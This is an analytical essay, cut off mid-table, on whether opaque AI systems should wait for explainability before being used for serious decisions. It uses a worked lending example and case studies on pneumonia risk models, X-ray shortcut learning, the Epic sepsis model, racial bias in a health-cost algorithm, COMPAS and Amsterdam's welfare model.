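# Explainability as a condition for deploying AI decisions: the argument and the state of the methods

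## The argument for waiting, and the terms it uses

Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular result. Banks, hospitals, employers and benefit offices use AI to score loan applications, read scans, sort job candidates and assess claims, and many of the most advanced systems give no reasons for their results. People have long disagreed about whether organisations should use such systems for serious decisions before researchers have found a way to explain their results.

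In April 2018, the British House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote in its report *AI in the UK* that it is "not acceptable to deploy" an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can generate "a full and satisfactory explanation for the decisions it will take". Deep neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting many internal values, could not yet meet that standard. The Committee added that for these networks, the rule "may mean delaying their deployment for particular uses until alternative solutions are found".

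The Committee stated the rule without qualification but hedged its consequence, saying that it "may" mean a delay for "particular uses". It thought full technical transparency, meaning that experts can inspect how a system works, was difficult or even impossible for some systems and often unhelpful to the public, and it did not ask for this from every system. Someone with the source code may still not know why the system made a particular decision. For most citizens and consumers, the Committee preferred explainability, where developers build a system so that it can give the information and logic behind its decisions. It did not define a "full and satisfactory" explanation and asked expert bodies to write guidance. The standard was bound to vary, since the owner of a self-driving car who asks about a route needs much less detail than an investigator who asks about a crash.

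UK ministers did not adopt the recommendation. The *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) warned that too much emphasis on transparency could deter the use of AI and so deny patients part of their care. The health department also objected that many important medical applications would rely on deep learning, and that the rule could disrupt programmes already under way.

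The Lords Committee was not alone in wanting explanations. The philosopher Robbins (2019) collected similar demands from Microsoft, Google, campaign groups and academics in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, which argues against them. Most of the principles Robbins quotes describe what AI should be like but not what should happen to systems that cannot yet comply. The Committee did specify what should happen to those systems, so its version is a better starting point for an argument about waiting.

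### Opaque systems, by secrecy and by complexity

The dispute is mainly about narrow AI, meaning systems built or used for one kind of task, such as scoring loan applications or reading mammograms. A general-purpose language model also counts as narrow AI when a bank uses it only to score applications.

Some narrow systems are not hard to understand, but opaque ones are. Engineers can record every calculation that an opaque system performs, but the calculations are too many, or too hard to interpret, for anyone to say why it gave one output and not another. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes both obstacles in deep neural networks. There are too many operations for anyone to survey, and a single operation does not represent anything a person would recognise, such as income or debt. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had earlier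 made a similar point about computer simulations, arguing that opacity arises when the relevant steps in a computation exceed what a human can follow. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) extends this point to machine learning.

One practical result is that mistakes are hard to foresee. Buijsman's example is Tesla's self-driving software, which mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the highway. Engineers generally find such errors by extensive testing, because they do not understand the system well enough to predict them.

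People may call a system a black box because it is too complex to understand or because its owner keeps it secret. The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates the two cases and gives COMPAS as an example of secrecy. US courts use this commercial tool in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin concludes from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. Publishing a deep neural network would help much less, because readers could see every number inside it and still be unable to say why it gave a particular output.

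Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) restates, has a further category, technical illiteracy, in which a user lacks the training to read a system that a specialist could read. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) stresses that Burrell drew these distinctions because different forms of opacity need different remedies. Disclosure addresses secrecy and expert help addresses a lack of training, and neither has to wait for a scientific advance. Only complexity gives a reason to hold a system back until research improves. Many commercial systems are both secret and complex, and for those disclosure is at best a first step.

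*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of the function a network has learned from the opacity of the training process that produced it. A refused applicant is mostly concerned with the learned function, because she wants to know why the finished system turned her down. The training process matters to her only so far as it helps explain that decision.

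### A lender and one refusal

The remaining terms are easier to define using a small, invented lender as an example. Its model receives four features, or items of information, about each applicant, and each is either yes or no. The features are independent of one another, and each is true of half the applicants.

| Feature | Points if true | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 30 | yes |
| Low debt | 20 | yes |
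| Two years in the job | 10 | no |
| Favoured postcode | 20, but only with steady income | no |

Approval needs 60 points. A favoured postcode adds 20 points only if the applicant also has a steady income. The four features give sixteen kinds of applicant, all equally common. Checking each kind shows that the formula reduces to a short rule: the lender approves applicants who have a steady income and at least two of the other three features. Four of the sixteen kinds qualify, so a quarter of applicants get a loan.

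Anna gets 30 points for a steady income, 20 for low debt, and none for anything else. The lender refuses her with a score of 50, and she sees only the refusal. In this debate, the lender is called the decision-maker, and Anna, whom the decision is about, is called the decision subject.

This model is simple. Anna can't see how it works because the lender keeps it secret, and the lender could explain it to her on one sheet of paper. The example is useful because the model's workings are known, so anyone can check an explanation of the refusal against what the model did. A real neural network doesn't come with a known answer to check against. Suppose instead that the same pattern of points is hidden among millions of numbers, and that even the lender's staff can see only the score of 50.

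### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. Anna's explanation would be that steady income gave her 30 points, low debt gave her 20, and the other features gave her none, so her total of 50 fell short of the required 60. A justification is an account of why a decision, or the use of a system, is acceptable, whatever caused the output. The lender might justify its decision by showing that people who score below 60 have too often failed to repay.

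A lender can have an explanation without a justification, or the reverse. A complete explanation of the scoring would expose the postcode bonus, which the lender might be unable to defend. A lender with an opaque network could produce figures showing that the network predicts repayment better than the loan officers did. Those figures would partly justify the network but would not answer Anna's question. Rudin cautions that an explanation in this sense concerns how a model works, not how the world works. The model awards 30 points for a steady income, but that does not show whether a steady income makes people repay.

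Explanations can also be false. Suppose the lender writes to Anna that her debts are too high. Banks often refuse people for that reason, so she may well believe it, but her low debt earned her the full 20 points. Jacovi and Goldberg, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The lender's letter is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

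Even a correct argument for the right answer can be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, in which faithfulness concerns how the model reached its answer, regardless of the best reasons for that answer. A loan officer might write a sensible case for refusing Anna and still misdescribe how Anna came to score 50.

There are two ways to get an explanation. The first is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output without a second tool. The lender's formula is an example, for anyone who can see it. Rudin declines to give a general definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. The second way is to produce a post-hoc explanation, using a separate procedure after an opaque model has given its output. In the form Rudin describes, this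 procedure is a second model that imitates most of the first model's behaviour. The worry about faithfulness applies mainly to post-hoc explanations, because an interpretable model is its own explanation.

### The argument in four premises

The Committee rested its rule largely on trust. It called intelligible systems a necessity if AI is to become a trusted tool. This seems a thin reason for holding back something useful, given that people trust plenty of machines they do not understand. A stronger case starts from checking, and Robbins states it clearly before going on to attack it. Serious decisions should not rest on inappropriate considerations, whether unethical ones such as skin colour or irrelevant ones such as a star sign, and opacity prevents anyone from knowing whether they do. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

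1. A decision that seriously affects someone must be open to a check that it rests on good information and not on bias.
2. Without an explanation, nobody can make that check.
3. Present methods do not supply such explanations for opaque systems.
4. No other safeguard makes the use of opaque systems acceptable in the meantime.

Therefore, further deployment of opaque systems for such decisions should wait.

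Premise 1 sets two requirements, one about information and one about bias. Anna's file may contain an error, such as a wrong starting date for her job, or the model may give weight to something with no bearing on repayment. Both are failures of information. The postcode bonus may be biased, because where people live can correlate with their ethnicity. The premise applies only to serious decisions, so it doesn't rule out an opaque system that recommends films.

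The argument depends heavily on premise 2, that checking without an explanation is impossible. This is a much stronger claim than that checking is difficult, and a single reliable method of checking from the outside would undermine it. The premise may also hold for information but fail for bias, or the reverse.

Premise 3 is a claim about the current state of the methods. In 2018 the Lords thought thorough explanations of deep neural networks were not yet possible, and a year later Robbins wrote that the more successful researchers could offer only educated guesses. Buijsman, writing in 2026, still finds that proper explanations are not available. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, describes one reason why progress is hard to judge: researchers cannot observe a model's decision-making directly, so they test faithfulness through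 indirect measures, whose results can vary by task and model. Because better methods could make premise 3 false, the argument supports a delay rather than a permanent ban.

Premise 4 is that no substitute for the check is good enough. The argument would not need this premise if every serious decision had to be open to the check without exception, because the first three premises would then rule out opaque systems on their own. Few people hold the requirement that strictly. Most would treat it as weighty but allow that something else might make up for a missing check, such as a strong record in testing or an appeal to a human being. Experts at the University of Edinburgh, for example, suggested to the Committee that critical systems be licensed if they pass standardised tests, whatever goes on inside them.

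Anyone who accepts all four premises should accept the conclusion. Buijsman acknowledges that a strict requirement would keep AI out of high-risk settings for now, and takes a softer view of the requirement partly for that reason. The argument doesn't apply to interpretable models, so a lender who publishes the points formula and follows it has no reason to wait.

### What "further deployment" covers

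Opaque systems are already in use, and Buijsman describes AI spreading through healthcare, the military and the public sector. Waiting therefore means holding off on further deployment. This includes installing a new opaque system for serious decisions, extending an existing one to another kind of decision or another group of people, and replacing a readable model with an opaque one.

The Committee's rule depends on the effect on a person's life, so it also covers systems that only advise. The Committee worried that the legal safeguards then before Parliament applied only to significant decisions taken "solely" by automated means. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had told it that few highly significant decisions are fully automated, since organisations more often use the systems as decision support. If a loan officer signs every refusal but always follows the score,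 Anna is no better off than she would be under a fully automated system.

The four premises apply equally to systems already in use, such as a network that has been refusing applicants for years, because none of them depends on when the system was installed. Someone who wants to stop only new deployments therefore needs a further reason. The most likely one is that withdrawing a system disrupts the people who depend on it and forces the organisation to replace it, possibly with an older procedure that nobody checked very carefully either. That may be a good reason to treat a running system more leniently than a proposed one, but it doesn't make the running system's decisions any easier to check.

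## Whether good information can be checked without an explanation

A decision that looks sound can rest on bad information in two ways. The system's data about the person may be wrong, or the system may rely on a pattern that held in its training data but does not hold where people now use the system. According to premise 2, nobody can check for either fault without an explanation.

Suppose Anna has been in her job for three years, but somebody typed the wrong starting date into her file. The correct date would give her 10 more points, bringing her to 60, and she would get the loan. No test of the model would reveal the mistake, because the model scored the information in the file correctly. Someone has to compare the file with the facts, and Anna can do that without an explanation if the lender shows her the file.

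An explanation might tell Anna where to look, which would matter more if her file had four thousand entries instead of four. But a true explanation can point away from the error. The lender could correctly tell her that she would have scored 70 and got the loan with a favoured postcode, but this gives her no reason to check her starting date. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) judge explanations of this kind, which state a change in the input that would have changed the result, to be an inefficient tool for finding errors in data. For false entries, then, seeing the file matters more than having an explanation. Bad patterns are harder to find because they don't show up in any one person's file.

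### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a large medical project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula that gives each feature a weight. Here, the AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

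The project still decided against using the networks on patients. It had also tried a system that produced readable rules, and one of them was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. The models predicted who would die after receiving the usual care, but the hospitals wanted to know who needed that care. If they had relied on a model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk, they could have sent home patients who needed intensive care to survive.

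The researchers knew how to correct a network for asthma, for example by removing that feature. They were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but people could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

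Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original researchers had not recognised as a problem. Reading the model led Caruana and colleagues to suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but they say that this needs further investigation. Settling the question would take medical knowledge.

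Ordinary testing would not have raised that suspicion. Developers usually train a model on some of their records and measure how well it predicts the outcomes in the rest. The asthmatics in the test records had also gone to intensive care, so a model with the asthma rule would correctly predict that most of them survived, and the rule would improve its score.

The case supports premise 2 less strongly than it may seem to. Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural network. Caruana and colleagues inferred from the rule-based system, probably correctly, that the network had learned the rule too. Once the researchers suspected asthma, they could have checked the network without looking inside it, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the predictions. The difficulty is knowing what to test. Someone could test the later dataset's 46 features one at a time, but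 there were also 1,035 possible pairs and far more combinations of three or four.

A strange shape in the readable model's graph for heart rate also led Caruana and colleagues to find that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. A zero meant that nobody had measured the patient's heart rate or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range that includes nearly all healthy people. An opaque model could do well on test records that used the same convention, but a hospital that entered real heart rates would be giving it numbers unlike any it had learned from.

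### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Medical records have named features that someone can vary, but an X-ray reaches a network as a grid of pixels, which makes it much harder to list the patterns the network might have picked up. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. The network trained on both scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

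Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network that could identify an image's source had a good clue to the diagnosis. Another network, trained only to identify the source, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each source. It relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Zech and colleagues also found that ranking patients only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

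Within a single hospital, knowing the hospital is no help. There the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so it did about as well in Indiana as it did at home. The misleading figure was the 0.931, which would have led a buyer to expect a much better product. (The Indiana figure is itself rough, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.)

To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall rate at 5% and changed only each source's share of the cases.

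| Pneumonia rate in training: Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the source of an image became a better predictor of pneumonia, the network's score rose on images from the hospitals it was trained on and fell on images from Indiana. Restricting a system to one hospital would not necessarily help, because an image's source can also predict pneumonia within a hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. A network could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly.

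DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found similar shortcuts in networks for detecting COVID-19. Like the developers of several published systems, they took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. The network lost half of its predictive performance when tested on images from a Spanish hospital region. Heat maps, which shade the parts of an image that most influenced the output, often highlighted the left-right markers. To confirm that the markers influenced the output, they swapped them between an infected and an uninfected patient's images. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient's image rose about a millionfold, more than in almost any of 1,000 swaps of random patches.

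The test at new hospitals showed that something was wrong, and the heat maps suggested what it was. The swap then confirmed the suspicion without anyone needing to understand the network. Such shortcuts can be hard to remove, however. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports that networks still learned clues to an image's source even after researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

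A network can also pass a test at a new hospital for the wrong reasons. DeGrave and colleagues point out that networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays at hospitals they have never seen. If more men than women had COVID-19 everywhere, a network could use sex as a shortcut and score well at any hospital. Zech and colleagues discuss a more dangerous case involving pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. Many X-rays that show the condition also show the chest tube used to treat it, and a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at any hospital where most such patients have already been treated, and then miss a new emergency patient who has no tube. As with asthma, the data contain the effects of care that the system is supposed to help doctors decide on.

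### The case for relying on a track record

Some philosophers think people can have good reason to trust a system whose workings they cannot see. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine dose-AI, a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that a given dose is right, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

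Durán and Jongsma also doubt that post-hoc explanations would give staff a better reason to trust dose-AI. A procedure meant to show how dose-AI works may itself be opaque or misleading, so staff would need a reason to trust the procedure too. Durán and Jongsma would rather look outside the system for evidence that it is reliable.

Statistics gives this view considerable support. Suppose a network makes 1,000 mistakes on 10,000 cases that were not in its training data, an observed error rate of 10%. If those cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, the standard error of that estimate is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 10,000), or 0.003. The true error rate is therefore very likely to be between 9.4% and 10.6%. The calculation uses only the network's answers, so it works equally well for a readable formula and for a network that nobody understands. Huang and Grote explain that opacity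 therefore doesn't matter for this way of establishing reliability.

The calculation is valid only if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the test cases. Both the mix of people and the relation between their features and the outcome must stay the same. A larger test reduces the margin of error, but it can't correct for a change in the population. In the X-ray studies, moving to another hospital broke this assumption. In the pneumonia case, using the model would have broken it, because asthma would no longer have predicted survival once doctors began sending asthmatics home. The average error rate can also be low even when most of the errors fall on a small group, such as asthmatics.

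Durán and Jongsma do not treat reliability as just a good test score, however. They list four kinds of evidence for it:

- developers have compared the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis shows that the results are not an accident of how someone built the model;
- the methods behind the system have a history of success or failure in use;
- experts in the field have judged the system and its results.

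Buijsman shows how demanding this is with a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The system might do well on a technical test, but it would still not count as reliable, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

That example is easy because anyone can see that the system uses faces. But a chest X-ray is a sensible input for diagnosing pneumonia. The problem is how the network uses the metal token, and an expert can't object to that without first finding out about it. So if reliability includes expert approval of the patterns a system relies on, experts need some way to see those patterns. Durán and Jongsma seem to accept part of this, since they say transparency is necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability.

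Their claim is also about belief rather than action. In their example, a system correctly detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. The reliability of the prediction doesn't settle who is right.

Others accept that shortcuts are a problem but doubt that explanations are the best remedy. Huang and Grote cite work arguing that explanations are most useful as a sanity check, and that developers can prevent more failures by preparing the data better or by using software that flags inputs unlike the training data. Such software might well have flagged X-rays from a new hospital, but it would not have caught the asthma rule, because the next asthmatic patient would have looked just like those in the training data.

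### A sepsis model that failed its outside tests

The best-documented recent failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can usually interpret, so it was opaque to hospitals mainly because Epic kept it proprietary.

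Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) describes an independent test on almost 40,000 hospital stays, which found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined several such tests, covering more than 900,000 cases, and found an AUC of 0.65.

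Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. The developers identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model in effect learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used 77,582 hospital stays to measure how a sepsis model's performance changed with the timing of the predictions counted. The AUC was 0.87 when every prediction up to discharge was counted, but fell to 0.62 when only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis were included. When the study also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun ordering tests or treatment for sepsis, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model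 had less information that early, which may account for part of the fall, but that is also when a warning would be most useful.

This is good evidence against premise 2. The researchers found a serious fault by comparing scores with outcomes, without an explanation of any prediction. But they did need to suspect that the model was following the doctors, since a test that counted every prediction would have given it 0.87. They also found the fault years after hospitals started using the model. These studies measured accuracy, so they don't show how many patients were harmed in the meantime.

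Epic's second version is further evidence for testing. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to read than the first, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The range was only slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. The more complex model outperformed the simpler one at every site and relied much less on what doctors had already noticed. Even so, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

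The new results also have limits. At settings that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so it could not show whether the model missed patients whose infection nobody suspected. The model still uses medication records among its inputs, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

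### Faults that appear only when people act

A hospital can test a model without risk to patients by running it silently, calculating scores that nobody uses. The four health systems did this with the old Epic model after switching to the new one. A silent run at a new hospital would probably have revealed the weaknesses of the X-ray networks and the first sepsis model before any doctor relied on them. But Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them on their own patients. Patients in those hospitals may be harmed by faults that testing could have found.

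A silent run would not have found the asthma rule, because doctors would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care. The fault would have appeared only when doctors began to follow the model and asthmatics began to die. Researchers could get better data by withholding treatment from randomly chosen patients, but this is usually unethical, as Caruana and colleagues say. So someone has to see or guess the pattern before the model goes into use.

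Lending can produce the same kind of fault. Suppose Anna's lender used to lend to people without a steady income only when a loan officer had confirmed that they had large savings. Most of them repaid, so a network trained on those records might learn that a steady income hardly matters. It would pass every test on past loans, because the officers had checked those borrowers' savings too. It would start to fail once it replaced the officers and nobody checked savings any more.

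Premise 2 is therefore too strong as a claim about information. People can find false entries by checking the file, and many bad patterns by testing a system in new places and at the right moments. The premise is much more plausible for patterns that past decisions created, because tests on past cases tend to confirm them. Even for these patterns, people may need less than the premise requires. A lender that discovered its network gave almost no weight to steady income would have good reason to stop and investigate, even if it couldn't explain why the network had refused Anna.

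## Whether bias can be found without an explanation

Bias is easier to look for than the asthma rule was, because someone who suspects it usually knows which groups to compare. Premise 2 could therefore be false for bias even if it is true for some of the bad patterns that past decisions leave in data.

The simplest kind of bias is direct use of a protected trait, a characteristic such as ethnicity or sex that organisations may not hold against people under discrimination law. Grabowicz and colleagues (2022) give the example of clerks who set interest rates on loans. Some clerks use a formula that ignores race, and others add a term for race to the same formula.

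A system that never receives the trait can still use a proxy, a feature that correlates with it. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) gives postcodes as an example, and the lender's postcode bonus may work this way.

Bias can also lie in the target, the quantity that a system learns to predict. Suppose a lender's records list customers as bad payers whenever a debt collector visited them, and collectors visited some neighbourhoods sooner than others. A model could predict those records perfectly and still be unfair to people in the neighbourhoods that collectors visited first.

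### Comparing approval rates

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that people who call for interpretable systems often treat interpretability as the goal, when it is only one possible way to achieve what they want, such as avoiding discrimination. According to Buijsman's account of her argument, anyone who can see how a system's outcomes are distributed can identify its biases, and developers can correct them with a range of techniques that do not require an explainable model.

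The argument works well on Anna's lender. In the favoured postcode, an applicant needs a steady income and either low debt or two years in the job. Three of the eight kinds of applicant there qualify, or 37.5%. Elsewhere an applicant needs all three, so only one kind in eight qualifies, or 12.5%. An outcome audit compares a system's decisions or errors across groups without looking inside it, and here it needs only a list of past decisions and postcodes. With 100 past applicants from each area, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so a 25-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

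The lender could close the gap from the outside too. If it lowered the pass mark from 60 to 40 for applicants outside the favoured postcode, 37.5% of them would get loans as well, and Anna would be one of them. Staff could find that figure by trying different pass marks on past applications, without knowing how the scores arise. (Setting a separate pass mark for each ethnic group would be more awkward, because the lender would then be using a protected trait directly.)

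### What the rates leave open

Comparing approval rates shows a gap but not which feature causes it. Suppose the lender's applicants come from two equally large ethnic groups, A and B, and it approves 32.5% of group A and 17.5% of group B. At least two situations would produce exactly those figures under the same formula.

| Situation | Favoured postcode (A / B) | Steady income (A / B) | Approved (A / B) |
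|---|---|---|---|
| The groups live in different places | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 32.5% / 17.5% |
| The groups have different incomes | 50% / 50% | 65% / 35% | 32.5% / 17.5% |

A finer audit can distinguish the two situations. Among applicants with a steady income, the lender approves 65% of group A and 35% of group B in the first situation, but 50% of each group in the second. But the auditor has to think of making that comparison, which is easy with four features and much harder with thousands.

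*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) develops a more systematic version for opaque systems that rank people. The auditor sees the features, the protected traits and the final ranking, but not the scoring. The method first removes whatever the observed features can account for, then tests whether rank and group are still associated. This avoids treating a gap as unfair just because one group has, say, more of the education that a job requires. Someone still has to decide which features are legitimate to consider, for example education but not postcode.

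That decision is about whether the unequal outcomes are justified. Grabowicz and colleagues note that such outcomes may be acceptable where an organisation has a "justified reason" or "business necessity" for them. The lender might try to show that people in the favoured postcode repay more often than otherwise similar people elsewhere.

The approval rates also don't show whether the lender wronged Anna in particular. The lender refuses seven of the eight kinds of applicant outside the favoured postcode, and only two of those seven would have got a loan if they had lived inside it. Anna belongs to one of the two. The lender could find this out without looking inside the system, by running her application again with the favoured postcode. But the result, that she would have got the loan with that postcode, is itself a counterfactual explanation. Premise 2 is therefore better supported for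 a single decision than for a whole group, even if the explanation needed is very modest.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex needs should get extra help. Such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had records for 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were White.

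Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same risk score from an algorithm and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and hospitals treated that as a measure of need. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

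*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered a single algorithm at one medical centre. But Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. This cut one measure of bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*.

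This is strong evidence for Krishnan's view. The researchers found the bias by comparing scores with patients' health, and the correction changed what the algorithm predicted. Neither step required explaining an individual score. The researchers did need to know what the algorithm was built to predict, but a manufacturer can state that design fact in a sentence.

An explanation might not have helped much. A faithful account of one patient's low score would have shown that her past care had cost little, which is a good reason to predict low costs in future. To see the problem, a doctor would have had to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict. An audit that compared the scores only with later spending could also have missed the problem, because it would have tested the algorithm against the same biased target. The researchers avoided this because they had separate records of how ill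 people were.

### When two fair tests disagree

An auditor also has to choose what to compare, and reasonable choices can conflict. The best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict rearrest. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica took the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants.

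Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. A score is calibrated if it corresponds to the same chance of reoffending whatever group a person belongs to. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend. The tool treated the two groups about equally by this test, and the small difference did not disadvantage Black defendants.

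Both sides could be right because the groups had different base rates. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. An invented example with rounder numbers shows why this difference matters. A tool assesses 100 people in each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its flags are correct.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
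|---|---|---|
| Later arrested again | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not arrested again | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to be arrested in both groups, but a person who will not be arrested is four times as likely to be flagged in group 1 as in group 2. The tool could equalise the rates in that last row only by making its flags less reliable for one group or by catching a different share of future arrests in each. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, cite the general result that equal rates of flagging, equal error rates and calibration cannot all hold at once when base rates differ.

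This weakens the claim that outcome distributions are enough to identify bias, since the same distribution supports two opposite verdicts. But it does not support premise 2. If Northpointe had published every step of the COMPAS calculation, readers would still have had to decide whether it matters more that flags are equally reliable or that innocent people run an equal risk of being flagged. The choice of what to predict is also open to question. COMPAS predicts arrests, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a well-calibrated score will reproduce that difference.

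### A readable model that was still biased

Amsterdam's welfare office tried harder than most organisations to avoid these problems. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out benefit applications that needed further investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and removed features that might be unfair. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each feature affects the score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and past benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

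The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and designed tests for the city to run on its own data. The newsroom's analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives results for the first version, which the city had trained on 3,400 past investigations. City investigators had rechecked the applications that version flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

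| First version of Smart Check | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
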